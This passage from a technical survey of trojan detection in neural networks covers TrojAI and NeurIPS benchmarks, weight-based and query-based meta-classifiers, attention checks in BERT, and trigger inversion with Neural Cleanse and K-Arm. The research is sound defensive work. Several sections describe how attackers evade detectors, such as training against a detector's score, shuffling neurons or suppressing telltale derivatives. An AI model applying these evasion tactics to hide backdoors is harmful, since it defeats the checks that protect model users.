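Subtracting the reference r from a model's weights t matters because of the division that follows. By itself, the subtraction only changes a linear classifier's constant, since w·(t − r) + b = w·t + (b − w·r), so it can't make the two groups easier to separate. If the weights of an array have a spread of 0.05 and fine-tuning moves them by about 0.001, dividing the original array by its standard deviation hardly affects the comparison between models. Dividing the difference by its own standard deviation puts lightly and heavily trained models on the same scale.

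Step 4 stops the largest arrays from crowding out small ones. A language model may have 20 million weights in its table of word representations and 64 in a normalisation layer, and the 64 may be more informative. Step 5 uses the absolute value to keep weights that are consistently lower in trojaned models as well as weights that are consistently higher.

For each classifier, the team tuned only the strength of regularisation, which penalises large coefficients. They ran 30 trials for each candidate value with a random tenth of the training models held out, and chose the value with the lowest cross-entropy.

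A weighted sum can detect a trojan that no single weight reveals. In the previous section's example, a trojan shifts 10,000 weights by a fiftieth of a standard deviation each. If those weights vary independently between models, their sum shifts by 200 and has a standard deviation of 100, in units of one weight's standard deviation. A shift of two standard deviations gives an AUC of about 0.92. This assumes that the classifier adds exactly those weights and that the trojan shifts the same ones every time.

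The main difficulty is finding the right weights with few labelled models. With 48 clean and 48 trojaned models, the AUC of an uninformative weight has a standard deviation of about 0.06. Among 25 million such weights, roughly 1,000 would reach an AUC above 0.74 or below 0.26 by chance. A high AUC for single weights on the training models is therefore weak evidence, so the method has to be judged by its scores on hidden models.

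### Results on the TrojAI leaderboards

Huster and colleagues submitted the same method to six rounds, retraining it on each round's models. The table compares their base configuration with the best competing entry in each round.

| Round | Task | Linear classifier, AUC | Linear classifier, CE | Best rival, AUC | Best rival, CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
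| 11 | Image classification | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 1.14 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

The same recipe won round 11 outright and came close to winning three others, which is more impressive because its rivals had generally tailored their methods to the round. In round 16 it ranked the models fairly well, but its probabilities were so poorly calibrated that its cross-entropy was no better than if it had always answered 0.5.

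Round 11 is also good evidence that the classifier was detecting trojans rather than some side effect of the training data. According to NIST's *image-classification-sep2022*, the organisers added spurious triggers to the training images of clean models while keeping the labels correct. A detector that only recognised training on odd-looking patches would have raised false alarms on those models. However, the round may also have suited weight analysis because its classifiers had up to about 130 classes, which NIST hoped would leave the networks less spare capacity.

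The method failed in round 13, where none of the team's seven submitted configurations scored above 0.56. Huster and colleagues attribute this to the training and test models having different distributions and triggers. The rival that reached 0.93 reconstructed triggers instead. ICSI's layer statistics outperformed the raw weights in rounds 13 and 16.

The other configurations show how much each step contributed. Without the reference model, the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.90 in round 10 and from 0.97 to 0.90 in round 15. Leaving out this step changed nothing in rounds 14 and 16, which had no pre-trained reference. Without array selection, the AUC fell to 0.91 in round 15 and 0.82 in round 16. The team describes its base configuration as the most reliable of the seven on TrojAI. If the team chose it after seeing the leaderboard, its scores slightly overstate its performance, but every configuration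 reached at least 0.90 in round 10 and 0.93 in round 11.

The need for labelled models of each architecture is a practical obstacle, since the method generally needed about 50 per classifier. Round 9 combined three language tasks with three architectures, which left only about 23 training models for each of the nine classifiers, and many of the classifiers performed poorly. After the organisers released the test models, Huster and colleagues added them to the training set and scored the classifiers on the separate holdout models. All nine then reached an AUC of at least 0.6, with an average of 0.77. On question answering, the hardest task, the method did better on the simpler Electra and DistilBERT models than on RoBERTa. That fits the idea that spare capacity hides trojans, although a comparison of three architectures can't establish it.

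### Sorting the weights

For models that don't share a starting point, Huster and colleagues tried flattening each array and sorting its values from smallest to largest. Networks A and B above then look identical, with −1, 1, 2, 3 for the first layer and −1, 4 for the second. If a trojan raises the 3 to 6, the last value of the first list is always 6 in trojaned networks and 3 in clean ones, and its AUC rises from 0.625 to 1.

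Sorting the weights keeps every value but discards which neurons each weight connects, so the sorted array is in effect a very fine-grained summary of the weight distribution. The table compares the base method with a version that differs only in the sorting.

| Source of models | Architecture | Dataset | AUC unsorted | AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2022 | Convolutional network | MNIST | 0.54 | 0.87 |
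| NeurIPS 2022 | ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| NeurIPS 2022 | ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| NeurIPS 2022 | Vision transformer | GTSRB | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI round 11 | MobileNet | Cityscapes | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI round 11 | ResNet | Cityscapes | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI round 11 | Vision transformer | Cityscapes | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting helped on the NeurIPS networks, which started from random weights, except where the score was already perfect. It hurt on the round 11 models, which started from pre-trained weights. Huster and colleagues suggest that models with a common origin represent concepts in the same places, so sorting destroys useful information.

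The size of the loss in round 11 is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. On the leaderboard, the sorted and unsorted versions both had an AUC of 0.99 for the whole round, but the three sorted scores in the table average 0.85. If the architectures were equally common, a third of all pairs would compare two models of the same architecture, and even a perfect ranking of the other pairs would give only about 0.95 overall. The two sets of scores must therefore come from different evaluations. Round 15 is clearer evidence that sorting can hurt performance. Its language models were also fine-tuned from pre-trained ones, and sorting lowered the leaderboard AUC from 0.97 to 0.81. Sorting made no difference in round 10.

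Even with sorting, the 2022 scores are lower than those of the competition's winners. The test labels were not public, so the team repeatedly held out and tested on a tenth of the 250 labelled networks for each dataset. An AUC of 0.87 on the MNIST part of the official test set would mean about 2,000 wrongly ordered pairs in that part alone, while Exness had about 50 on the whole test set.

Another option is to put the neurons back into a common order before comparing models. Ainsworth and colleagues reorder one network's neurons until its weights match those of another as closely as possible. Finding the best order for all layers at once is computationally intractable in general, so their algorithm reorders one layer while holding the others fixed, which is an easy matching problem, and cycles through the layers until nothing improves. The algorithm takes seconds to a few minutes. Huster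 and colleagues tried aligning models before detection, as well as using singular vectors and other ways of sorting, but none reliably beat plain sorting.

### The effect of a shared starting point

The unsorted scores of 0.54 and 0.44 are about what guessing would give. A detector that relies on the raw positions of weights can therefore do very well in rounds 10, 11 and 15 and still be useless on independently trained models. The models in these benchmarks share starting points because the organisers used a few public pre-trained networks for each round, and entrants could obtain the same ones.

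A common origin can't explain all the good results. The unsorted method also scored 1.00 on the CIFAR-100 networks, and it reached 1.00 and 0.89 in rounds 14 and 16, where the agents started from random weights. Some parameters keep their meaning without a common origin, such as a classifier's output biases, which follow the order of the classes. A trojan that shifted most of an array in the same direction would also remain detectable after any reordering. Huster and colleagues do not test either explanation.

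A shared starting point is also common outside competitions, since many people fine-tune public models. Often they distribute only a LoRA adapter, a small file that stores the difference between the fine-tuned model and its base in compressed form, so a detector doesn't have to subtract the base weights. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) computes five spectral statistics of this difference for each of four kinds of attention matrix. A logistic regression on these 20 numbers classified every unseen test adapter correctly in three families of language models with two to three billion parameters. The method uses the known base model but relies on spectral statistics instead of individual weights, so it doesn't require identifying which position matters.

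An attacker could sabotage a position-based detector, with no downside, by shuffling the neurons of a trojaned model before releasing it. If the defender knows the base model, the shuffling should be easy to notice and to undo with an alignment algorithm. Otherwise, the defender would have to use features that don't depend on neuron order.

### Detecting models with unseen triggers

Huster and colleagues also tested whether a detector trained on one kind of trigger would recognise models with another. They trained 400 three-layer fully connected and five-layer convolutional networks from scratch on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. Some networks had a checkerboard trigger, some had a watermark and the rest were clean. Both triggers worked essentially every time and left accuracy on clean images unchanged.

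The team trained the detector on all the networks with one trigger and half of the clean networks, and tested it on the rest, so it had no labelled examples of the test trigger.

| Architecture | Training trigger | Test trigger | AUC unsorted | AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Convolutional | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.45 | 0.97 |
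| Fully connected | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Convolutional | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.47 | 0.99 |

With sorting, the trained detector transferred well without retuning, although the fully connected networks lost some accuracy in one direction of transfer. The two triggers evidently affect the distribution of the weights in similar ways. When the team mixed the triggers in training and testing, 20 training models were enough for an AUC above 0.95.

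Only the trigger changed in this experiment, while the dataset and architecture stayed the same. The clean networks were also trained without spurious patterns, unlike those in TrojAI's round 11, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise networks trained on altered images. The method's failure in round 13 suggests that larger changes can defeat it, although the team tried both sorted and unsorted weights there and neither worked.

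### Networks that ignore neuron order

SRI, a research institute that led another TrojAI team, wanted a classifier that could learn its own features from raw weights but would give the same answer for any order of the neurons. Reese and colleagues explain the design by starting with a general quadratic function of N numbers, which has 1 + N + N² coefficients. Requiring the same output for every order of the numbers forces most of the coefficients to be equal, and only four free ones remain:

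f(x) = a + bΣxᵢ + cΣxᵢ² + d(Σxᵢ)²

For x = (2, 5), the three sums are 7, 29 and 49, and they are the same for (5, 2). With 1,000 inputs, the requirement reduces the number of coefficients from 1,001,001 to four, which is useful when labelled models are scarce.

A weight matrix needs a richer version because its rows and columns can be reordered separately. SRI's network multiplies entries that share a row or column and sums the products, which lets it learn features similar to singular values. It alternates these sums with ordinary trainable layers. Related work, such as *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (2023), builds the symmetry into a network that processes all layers of another network together. Reese and colleagues contrast this with SRI's focus on more complex patterns within single matrices.

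SRI also made its detector ignore the order of the layers so it could handle unfamiliar architectures. One version took two 100-bin histograms for each layer, one of the weights and one of the eigenvalues, while the other version took the raw weights.

| Round | Input | AUC | CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Histograms | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| 10 | Histograms | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| 11 | Histograms | 0.68 | 0.75 |
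| 12 | Histograms | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 12 | Raw weights | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 14 | Histograms | 0.98 | 0.20 |

Linear weight classification outscored SRI's method in all three rounds for which both teams have published scores, most clearly in round 11, where it reached 0.99 against SRI's 0.68. Reese and colleagues suggest that the histograms may have lost too much information and that ignoring the order of the layers may have been a mistake. Swapping two layers normally changes what a network computes, unlike reordering neurons within a layer along with their connections.

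SRI could test the raw-weight version only in round 12, where the malware classifiers had a few small layers. Processing ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights needed more memory than a 24-gigabyte graphics card has. The weights take up only about 40 megabytes, which leaves room for roughly 600 intermediate numbers per weight. But with the settings in SRI's sample code, the first step of each layer produces 128 numbers per weight, and training has to keep most of the intermediate results.

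In round 12 the learned features beat SRI's histograms, with an AUC of 0.80 against 0.67, which the team took as a promising sign. ICSI's layer statistics did far better, with an AUC of 0.99.

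## Classifiers trained on how a model responds to inputs

A detector can also run the suspect model on chosen inputs and pass its outputs, activations or gradients to a meta-classifier. Outputs don't depend on the order of the hidden neurons, and a ten-class model returns ten numbers per input however many weights it has. The hard part is choosing useful inputs without knowing the trigger.

### Learning the queries

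Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, treated the inputs as something to learn. Their method, Meta Neural Trojan Detection, is the MNTD baseline of the 2022 NeurIPS challenge. It needs models f₁ to f_n with known labels, where bᵢ is 1 if fᵢ is trojaned and 0 if it is clean. Every model receives the same k inputs, called queries, and the program joins its outputs into one list:

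R(fᵢ, X) = [fᵢ(x₁), …, fᵢ(x_k)]

With ten queries and ten classes, the list has 100 numbers. A two-layer network C with parameters θ turns it into a score, and training solves

minimise over X and θ: Σᵢ L(C_θ(R(fᵢ, X)), bᵢ)

where L is the cross-entropy. The minimum is over the queries X as well as the classifier's parameters. The labelled models are differentiable, so the program can calculate how a small change to any pixel of a query would affect the loss. The queries start as random noise and improve along with the classifier.

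Suppose an input has two features, x₁ for ordinary content and x₂ for the trigger, and that clean models output 2x₁ while trojaned models output 2x₁ + 4x₂. Every model outputs 2 for the query (1, 0), so this query can't distinguish them. Changing x₂ to 0.5 leaves the clean outputs at 2 and raises the trojaned ones to 4. Gradient descent can find this change because x₂ affects only the trojaned models. In practice, each trojaned model has its own trigger, so a few queries have to affect the outputs of models with many different trojans.

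Xu and colleagues assumed that the defender has no labelled models and must train some, called shadow models, on a small clean dataset. For each task, they trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 trojaned shadow models using 2% of the original training data. They randomly chose the trigger, transparency, target label and share of poisoned data for each trojaned model so that the meta-classifier would not specialise in one attack. The shadow models did not need to be accurate, and on CIFAR-10 they classified 39% of images correctly, compared with 61% for the clean models under test.

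Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, used nearly the same objective with a simpler classifier. To favour smooth patterns, they added a penalty λ Σⱼ TV(xⱼ), where TV, the total variation, is the sum of absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. They trained 1,000 to 2,000 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture, half of them trojaned, and tested only on triggers absent from training. The table gives the AUC with random noise as input and with learned patterns.

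| Dataset and architecture | Ten noise inputs | One learned pattern | Ten learned patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VGG-like | 0.86 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-like | 0.59 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| GTSRB, VGG-like | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-like | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-like | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Learning the inputs clearly helped. Kolouri and colleagues suspect that each pattern comes to contain many possible triggers, so a trojaned network is likely to react to at least one of them. Patterns trained on triggers of one size still worked on another, but less well, with an AUC of 0.83 when trained on large triggers and tested on small ones, and 0.80 the other way around.

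MNTD's AUC averaged 0.97 over nine combinations of dataset and attack, covering images, speech, electricity use and film reviews. The lowest score was 0.89, on the reviews. Gradient descent can't adjust words directly, so for the review models the team entered its queries at the embedding layer, where words are already lists of numbers. The trained detector also worked without retraining on attacks outside its training set. It scored at least 0.98 when the trigger moved every class to the next one instead of to a single target. Its AUC fell to between 0.81 and 0.90 on cat and dog classifiers whose architectures were not in its training set.

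Both methods failed against an attacker who knew the trained queries and classifier. Such an attacker can add the detector's score to the training loss and make the trojaned model look clean with almost no loss of accuracy. Xu and colleagues responded by giving the classifier random secret parameters and tuning only the queries, so the attacker has to train against a different random classifier. Under this attack, the average AUC was about 0.89, but it was 0.76 for triggers blended into CIFAR-10 images.

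### Why the 2022 challenge networks were harder

MNTD's AUROC of 63.4% in the 2022 detection track was far below these early results. The way the organisers trained the trojans may explain the gap.

Ordinary trojan training can also change how a network responds to inputs without the trigger. In Kolouri and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, classifiers using networks' responses to noise inputs reached AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94, even though the noise was not designed to resemble triggers. The challenge organisers penalised trojaned networks for differing from clean ones, which should remove many of these side effects.

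Training the networks to ignore inexact triggers probably hurt MNTD as well. Without such training, randomly chosen patterns often activate a trojan, and the organisers built a separate detector on this weakness. A query made of many approximate triggers would exploit it too. In the challenge, every patch trojan had its own random pattern, size and position, so a few queries could not contain a close copy of each one.

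A shortage of training networks is a weaker explanation, because the challenge supplied 250 labelled networks per dataset and Xu and colleagues had already obtained good results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 256.

The evasive track gives more direct evidence, because the dataset stayed the same and only the planting method changed. Mazeika and colleagues report that the best of three baseline detectors, including MNTD, reached an AUROC of 94.1% on standard trojans and 73.9% on the organisers' own evasive ones. The winning entrants then reduced MNTD's performance to chance. The organisers had retrained MNTD on the submitted networks, so this was harder than evading a fixed classifier. The results do not separate the effect of making trojaned networks resemble clean ones from the effect of making them ignore inexact triggers.

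### Responses inside image classifiers

Other detectors measure what happens inside the model. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020) describes a detector for TrojAI image classifiers that raises the activity of selected neurons step by step and records how the model's accuracy on each class changes. An encoder then treats the classes as an unordered set, so the same detector can handle models with different numbers of classes. The paper claims a 10% improvement over earlier methods.

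SRI also looked for groups of neurons that become active together. It represented the correlations between neurons as a network and searched that network for loops. In trojaned models, the loops included shortcuts between early and late layers. A trigger might produce such a shortcut because a simple pattern can determine the model's output without the usual intermediate processing.

### Jacobians of reinforcement-learning agents

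SRI had its clearest success with response features on the grid-world rounds, where trojaned agents walk into lava. Acharya, Zhou and colleagues looked for differences in how an agent evaluates its observations when it chooses an action (*Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). Reese and colleagues describe the detector, which works in five steps.

1. Run the agent without a trigger and collect the states it observes.
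2. For each state, compute the Jacobian, the table of derivatives ∂zₐ/∂xⱼ, where xⱼ is one number in the observation and zₐ is the agent's score for action a. Do the same for the agent's value output, its estimate of how much reward will follow.
3. Flatten the derivatives into a list and add measurements of the entropy of the action probabilities, which is high when the agent is undecided.
4. Give the lists from all the states to a DeepSets network. This network applies the same function φ to every list, adds the results and applies a second function ρ, so its output is ρ(Σ φ(sᵢ)).
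5. Train the DeepSets network on agents with known labels to output the probability of a trojan.

The sum in step 4 doesn't depend on the order of the states, so the classifier doesn't have to learn from examples that order is irrelevant.

A derivative is negative if increasing an input lowers the score of an action. In a clean agent, the inputs that represent lava should have negative derivatives for the action that leads into it. SRI found no such negative attribution in its example of a trojaned agent, even though the trojaned agent also avoids lava when there is no trigger. Two invented agents illustrate how this is possible. Each agent moves forward if the score for "forward" is above 0 and turns otherwise. The inputs "open", "lava" and "trigger" are 1 when present and 0 when absent.

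| | Clean agent | Trojaned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "forward" | 2 × open − 3 × lava | 2 × open − 1 + 3 × trigger |
| Open floor ahead | 2, moves forward | 1, moves forward |
| Lava ahead | −3, turns | −1, turns |
| Lava ahead, trigger present | −3, turns | 2, moves forward |
| Derivative with respect to lava | −3 | 0 |

The agents behave identically until the trigger appears, but the trojaned one avoids the lava only because it prefers open floor. Training could favour this solution because the agent has to enter lava whenever the trigger is present, and a strong fixed aversion would make that harder. Learning to associate lava with reward can distort the agent's value output in a similar way.

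A trojaned agent could instead penalise lava except when the trigger appears, with a score such as 2 × open − 3 × lava × (1 − trigger) + trigger. In states without the trigger, the derivative with respect to lava would be −3, as in the clean agent. The derivative with respect to the trigger might still reveal the trojan, but only if the classifier had learned to use that derivative. An attacker could also penalise unusual derivatives during training, much as attackers did with MNTD's score.

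The Jacobian detector reached an AUC of 99% on rl-lavaworld-jul2023 (round 14) when it sampled enough clean states over long episodes. It then reached 98% on rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 (round 16) "without any tuning for the new environments". ICSI's layer statistics and linear weight classification both scored lower on round 16, even though their teams had retrained them on that round's agents. Another entry did better than the Jacobian detector, with a perfect AUC.

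This is strong evidence that a trained detector can transfer to new environments. But the change was limited, because lava was the hazard in both rounds and a detector could rely on the same lack of aversion to it. Acharya and colleagues also claim that the signature carries over to modified architectures.

### Attention drawn to the trigger

Attention weights are another internal response to measure in text models. In a transformer, the design behind most modern language models, each attention head gives every token a set of weights over all the tokens in the text. These weights add up to 1 and determine how much information the token receives from each of the others.

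In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) examined sentiment classifiers built on BERT, an early transformer. They looked for attention heads in which most tokens attended most to the same token, such as "brilliant" or a full stop. When they inserted the trigger into a trojaned model's input, many of these heads shifted their focus to the trigger, whatever the sentence was about.

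The contrast was clearest for heads that normally focused on punctuation or other separators. Across four review datasets, 80% to 93% of trojaned models had at least one such head that switched, compared with at most 1% of clean models. When the team disabled all the affected heads, accuracy on inputs with the trigger rose by 22 to 32 percentage points. These heads contributed to the trojan's effect, but much of the effect remained without them.

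The team's detector, AttenTD, isn't given the trigger, so it has to search for it. It inserts 5,486 neutral words one at a time into clean sentences and keeps those that change the model's label for at least 90% of the sentences. It also combines the five most suspicious words into phrases. If the heads focus their attention on any of these candidates, the detector classifies the model as trojaned. Checking attention helps exclude words that change the prediction for other reasons.

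AttenTD had an AUC of 0.94 to 0.97 on models that Lyu and colleagues had trained themselves, while Universal Litmus Patterns scored only 0.50 to 0.68. The team attributes the poor results of image-based methods to text being made of discrete tokens. The comparison also favoured AttenTD because the team took both the word triggers and the search list from neutral words in the same lexicon, so the list could contain the actual trigger.

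The location of the trojan matters too. NIST's published code for round 5 planted trojans in the classifier on top of BERT and left BERT unchanged. Such a trojan cannot alter BERT's attention weights, and Lyu and colleagues modified the code to train both BERT and the classifier.

### Pooling outputs across language tasks

In *Task-Agnostic Detector for Insertion-Based Backdoor Attacks*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested AttenTD on the sentence classifiers from TrojAI's round 9 and got an AUC of only 0.60. Their new detector, TABDet, uses the model's final outputs instead of attention, so one classifier can cover sentence classification, question answering and entity recognition (marking the names of people, places and organisations).

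TABDet takes 62,599 short phrases from a collection of Google Books text and inserts each one into eight clean examples, once at the front and once at the rear. It records log-probabilities for each of the 16 resulting inputs, including the correct answer's. In the paper's example, the word "really" in "Today is really a good day" is a trigger. A clean model gives the correct label, positive, a log-probability of −0.0001, while a trojaned model gives it −5.94, a probability of about 0.3%.

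The phrase list does not need to contain the whole trigger, because fragments often work. Two words from a longer trigger reduced the accuracy of trojaned sentence classifiers from 97% to 20%, while the full trigger reduced it to 2%. Training a model to ignore fragments, as the 2022 challenge organisers did with similar image patterns, would probably make TABDet much weaker.

Each phrase gives 32 outputs for sentence classification, 96 for question answering and 228 for entity recognition. An output in one task has no counterpart in another, so TABDet compares distributions. It summarises each output's values over all the phrases with a histogram and quantiles, with most of the quantiles near the two extremes. It then takes quantiles across the outputs, which gives a table of the same size for every task, and a small neural network classifies the table.

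The extreme values matter because few phrases affect the trojan. Suppose six of the 62,599 phrases lower a log-probability from 0 to −6. The average falls by less than 0.001, but the lowest 0.01% of values drop to around −6. Replacing the quantiles with averages reduced the overall AUC from 0.94 to 0.59. Using only the minimum gave an AUC of 0.56, perhaps because a single odd phrase can produce a very low value even in a clean model.

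The team trained TABDet on the 210 labelled models from round 9 and evaluated it on 210 test models. PICCOLO, another detector in the comparison, reconstructs trigger words.

| Detector | Sentence classification, AUC | Question answering, AUC | Entity recognition, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttenTD | 0.60 | – | – |
| PICCOLO | 0.87 | – | 0.72 |
| TABDet, trained on each task separately | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
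| TABDet, trained on all three tasks | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

Training on all the tasks together helped mainly with sentence classification, which had only 60 labelled models of its own. TABDet scored well above SRI's weight histograms on the same round, but the comparison is rough because the TABDet team ran its own evaluation.

TABDet depends heavily on the phrase list. Using 24,267 two-word phrases instead lowered the overall AUC to 0.81. Entity recognition is harder because even a harmless phrase can change which words count as names. The method also can't find triggers, such as a particular writing style, that aren't inserted text. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) still lists the last two problems as limitations.

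### What the methods require

MNTD and Universal Litmus Patterns need gradients only to learn their queries, and those gradients come from models the defender already has. Testing a suspect model then requires only its outputs. The Jacobian detector and AttenTD need access to the suspect model's internals.

| Method | Inputs | Labelled models | Taken from the suspect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD | Ten learned queries | 4,096 shadow models, trained on a small clean dataset | Outputs |
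| Universal Litmus Patterns | Up to ten learned patterns | 800 to 1,000 | Outputs |
| Jacobian detector | Clean states from running the agent | Clean and trojaned agents | Gradients and action probabilities |
| AttenTD | Clean sentences and a word list | None for training | Outputs and attention weights |
| TABDet | Eight clean examples per task and a phrase list | 210 | Outputs |

MNTD and TABDet also do their heavy computing at different stages. On MNIST, MNTD took about 14 hours to prepare, nearly all of it spent training shadow models, and then 2.6 milliseconds to check each suspect model. TABDet runs about a million inputs through every model it checks.

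## Reconstructing triggers in image classifiers and object detectors

Unlike a meta-classifier, trigger inversion shows what might activate the trojan. It uses the suspect network and some clean images to search for a pattern that changes the network's output. The search nearly always finds one, even in a clean network, so the trojan detector also has to decide whether the pattern is abnormal.

### The smallest mask for each label

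*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, is based on the observation that a trojan makes its target label unusually easy to reach. Making a classifier label every traffic sign "speed limit" normally requires changing a large part of each picture. If an attacker has planted a yellow square as a trigger, changing the pixels under that square is enough.

The method treats each label in turn as a possible target t. It looks for a pattern Δ, which has a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel and sets how much of the pattern shows. Applied to a clean image x, they give

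x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Gradient descent then adjusts both to solve

minimise over m and Δ: Σₓ L(t, f(x′)) + λ Σᵢ mᵢ

where f is the network, L is the cross-entropy for label t and Σᵢ mᵢ is the size of the mask. A larger λ favours smaller masks. The program adjusts λ as it goes, so that the pattern still moves more than 99% of the clean images to label t.

A network with ten labels yields ten mask sizes. To judge whether one is abnormally small, Wang and colleagues used the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median:

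anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The method flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

| Label | Mask size | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 3 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 71 | 6 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 58 | 7 | 0.86 |
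| 3 | 66 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 14 | 51 | 6.25 |
| 5 | 75 | 10 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 69 | 4 | 0.49 |
| 7 | 60 | 5 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 73 | 8 | 0.98 |
| 9 | 64 | 1 | 0.12 |

The median size is 65 and the median distance is 5.5, so the divisor is 8.15. Label 4 is a clear outlier, and the method reports the network as trojaned with label 4 as the target. Medians are useful here because one extreme value barely changes them. With the mean and standard deviation, label 4 would be less than three standard deviations from the mean, because its own small mask inflates the standard deviation. But if the attacker had used a larger trigger and label 4 had needed a mask of 50, its index would have been 15/8.15 = 1.84, and the method would have reported the network as clean.

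Wang and colleagues tried the method on six trojaned classifiers and their clean counterparts. The index was above 3 for every trojaned classifier and below 2 for every clean one. The method identified each trojaned model's target label, although on a face classifier covering 1,283 people it also flagged 23 labels that nobody had attacked.

The reconstructed pattern can differ from the planted one. For a 16-pixel trigger on MNIST, the search found a mask of size 12 in the right place. In another model, the planted trigger covered 3,481 pixels, but the search found a mask of size 311 elsewhere in the image. The search returns the smallest pattern that works, and the network may never have learned the trigger's exact shape.

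### K-Arm and the problem of time

This search took much more computation in TrojAI because many of the triggers were class-conditional. A network with N classes needs N searches for global triggers and N(N − 1) for triggers that turn one particular class into another, or N² in total. With 23 classes, that is 529 searches. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that Neural Cleanse could not finish a 23-class model from round 2 within 15 hours. The time limit in that round averaged about ten minutes per model.

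Running every search for a few steps and keeping only the labels with the smallest masks worked poorly in TrojAI, because the true target often starts with a large mask. This shortcut, which Wang and colleagues had already proposed for networks with many labels, had an average accuracy of 58% on the training models of the first four rounds. ABS, which looks for suspicious neurons before it searches for a trigger, has a similar weakness. In one round 1 model, it examined the ten most suspicious neurons, but the one that carried the trojan ranked 134th.

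Shen and colleagues, part of the TrojAI team led by Purdue University, built K-Arm, a scanner that never permanently discards a label. It is based on the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines, called arms, with unknown payouts. In K-Arm, each possible target label, or pair of source and target labels, is one arm.

1. Optimise every arm for two short rounds. A round ends when the search finds a smaller mask that still moves at least 99% of the images, or gives up.
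2. Score each arm: A = (first mask size − current mask size) / time spent + 10⁵ / current mask size.
3. With probability 0.7, run another round on the arm with the highest score. Otherwise, pick an arm at random.
4. Repeat until a mask is small enough or the time runs out. Report a trojan if the smallest mask is below 300.

(The paper prints the first difference in step 2 the other way round, which would penalise progress. Its text makes clear that faster shrinking should raise the score.)

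Suppose the search has spent 20 seconds on each of two labels. The mask for label A has shrunk from 2,000 to 1,200, so its score is 40 + 83 = 123. The mask for label B has shrunk from 950 to 900, so its score is 2.5 + 111 = 114. K-Arm works on A next, although B still has the smaller mask. Later, when all the masks are shrinking slowly, the second term dominates and the search concentrates on the smallest mask. The random choices allow K-Arm to return to labels with low scores.

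Even so, the true target does not always end up with the smallest mask. In samples of 100 trojaned models per round, it had the smallest mask in 60% to 70% of models after the first two rounds of optimisation, and in about 90% at the end.

Shen and colleagues also found a way to drop unpromising arms before starting that takes little computation. A trojaned network was trained on many ordinary pictures with the target label, so it tends to give that label a fairly high score even on clean images. K-Arm keeps a label as a possible global target only if its score is among the top 25% of labels for at least 65% of the clean images. For a source-target pair, the target label's score must be in the top 25% for at least 90% of the images from the source class. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, this reduced the search for global triggers from 1,000 arms to 20.

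The Purdue team reports a 62% to 99% reduction in scanning time compared with ABS and Neural Cleanse, according to Reese and colleagues. The 99% figure is consistent with rounds 2 to 4, where Neural Cleanse needed more than 30,000 seconds per model. In round 1, which had only five classes per model and needed no pre-screening, K-Arm took about half as long as ABS.

### False alarms from natural trojans

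Winning these rounds required more than speed, because clean TrojAI models contained many patterns that behaved like triggers. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a clean round 2 model. Two of its classes were blue octagons that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. A patch resembling one symbol made the model classify images of the first class as the second, and it was as small as many planted triggers. Liu and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of the 552 clean training models in that round had natural trojans of this kind.

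A stricter size limit does not solve the problem, because the planted polygons in round 2 covered anywhere from 85 to 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues let ABS search for patches of up to 3,200 pixels, it falsely flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models. The organisers responded in round 3 with adversarial training, which makes classes harder to confuse. The number of false alarms fell but remained high for large patches.

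K-Arm searches for triggers in both directions between two classes. If the classes look alike, small patches turn each into the other, whereas a planted class-conditional trigger makes only one direction easy. K-Arm therefore divides each pair's score by the score of the reverse pair and gives priority to pairs with a large ratio. Shen and colleagues measured each addition's contribution on labelled training models, excluding those with filter triggers.

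| Version | Round 2 AUC | Round 2 seconds per model | Round 3 AUC | Round 3 seconds per model | Round 4 AUC | Round 4 seconds per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic K-Arm | 0.77 | 1,957 | 0.80 | 1,740 | 0.81 | 1,624 |
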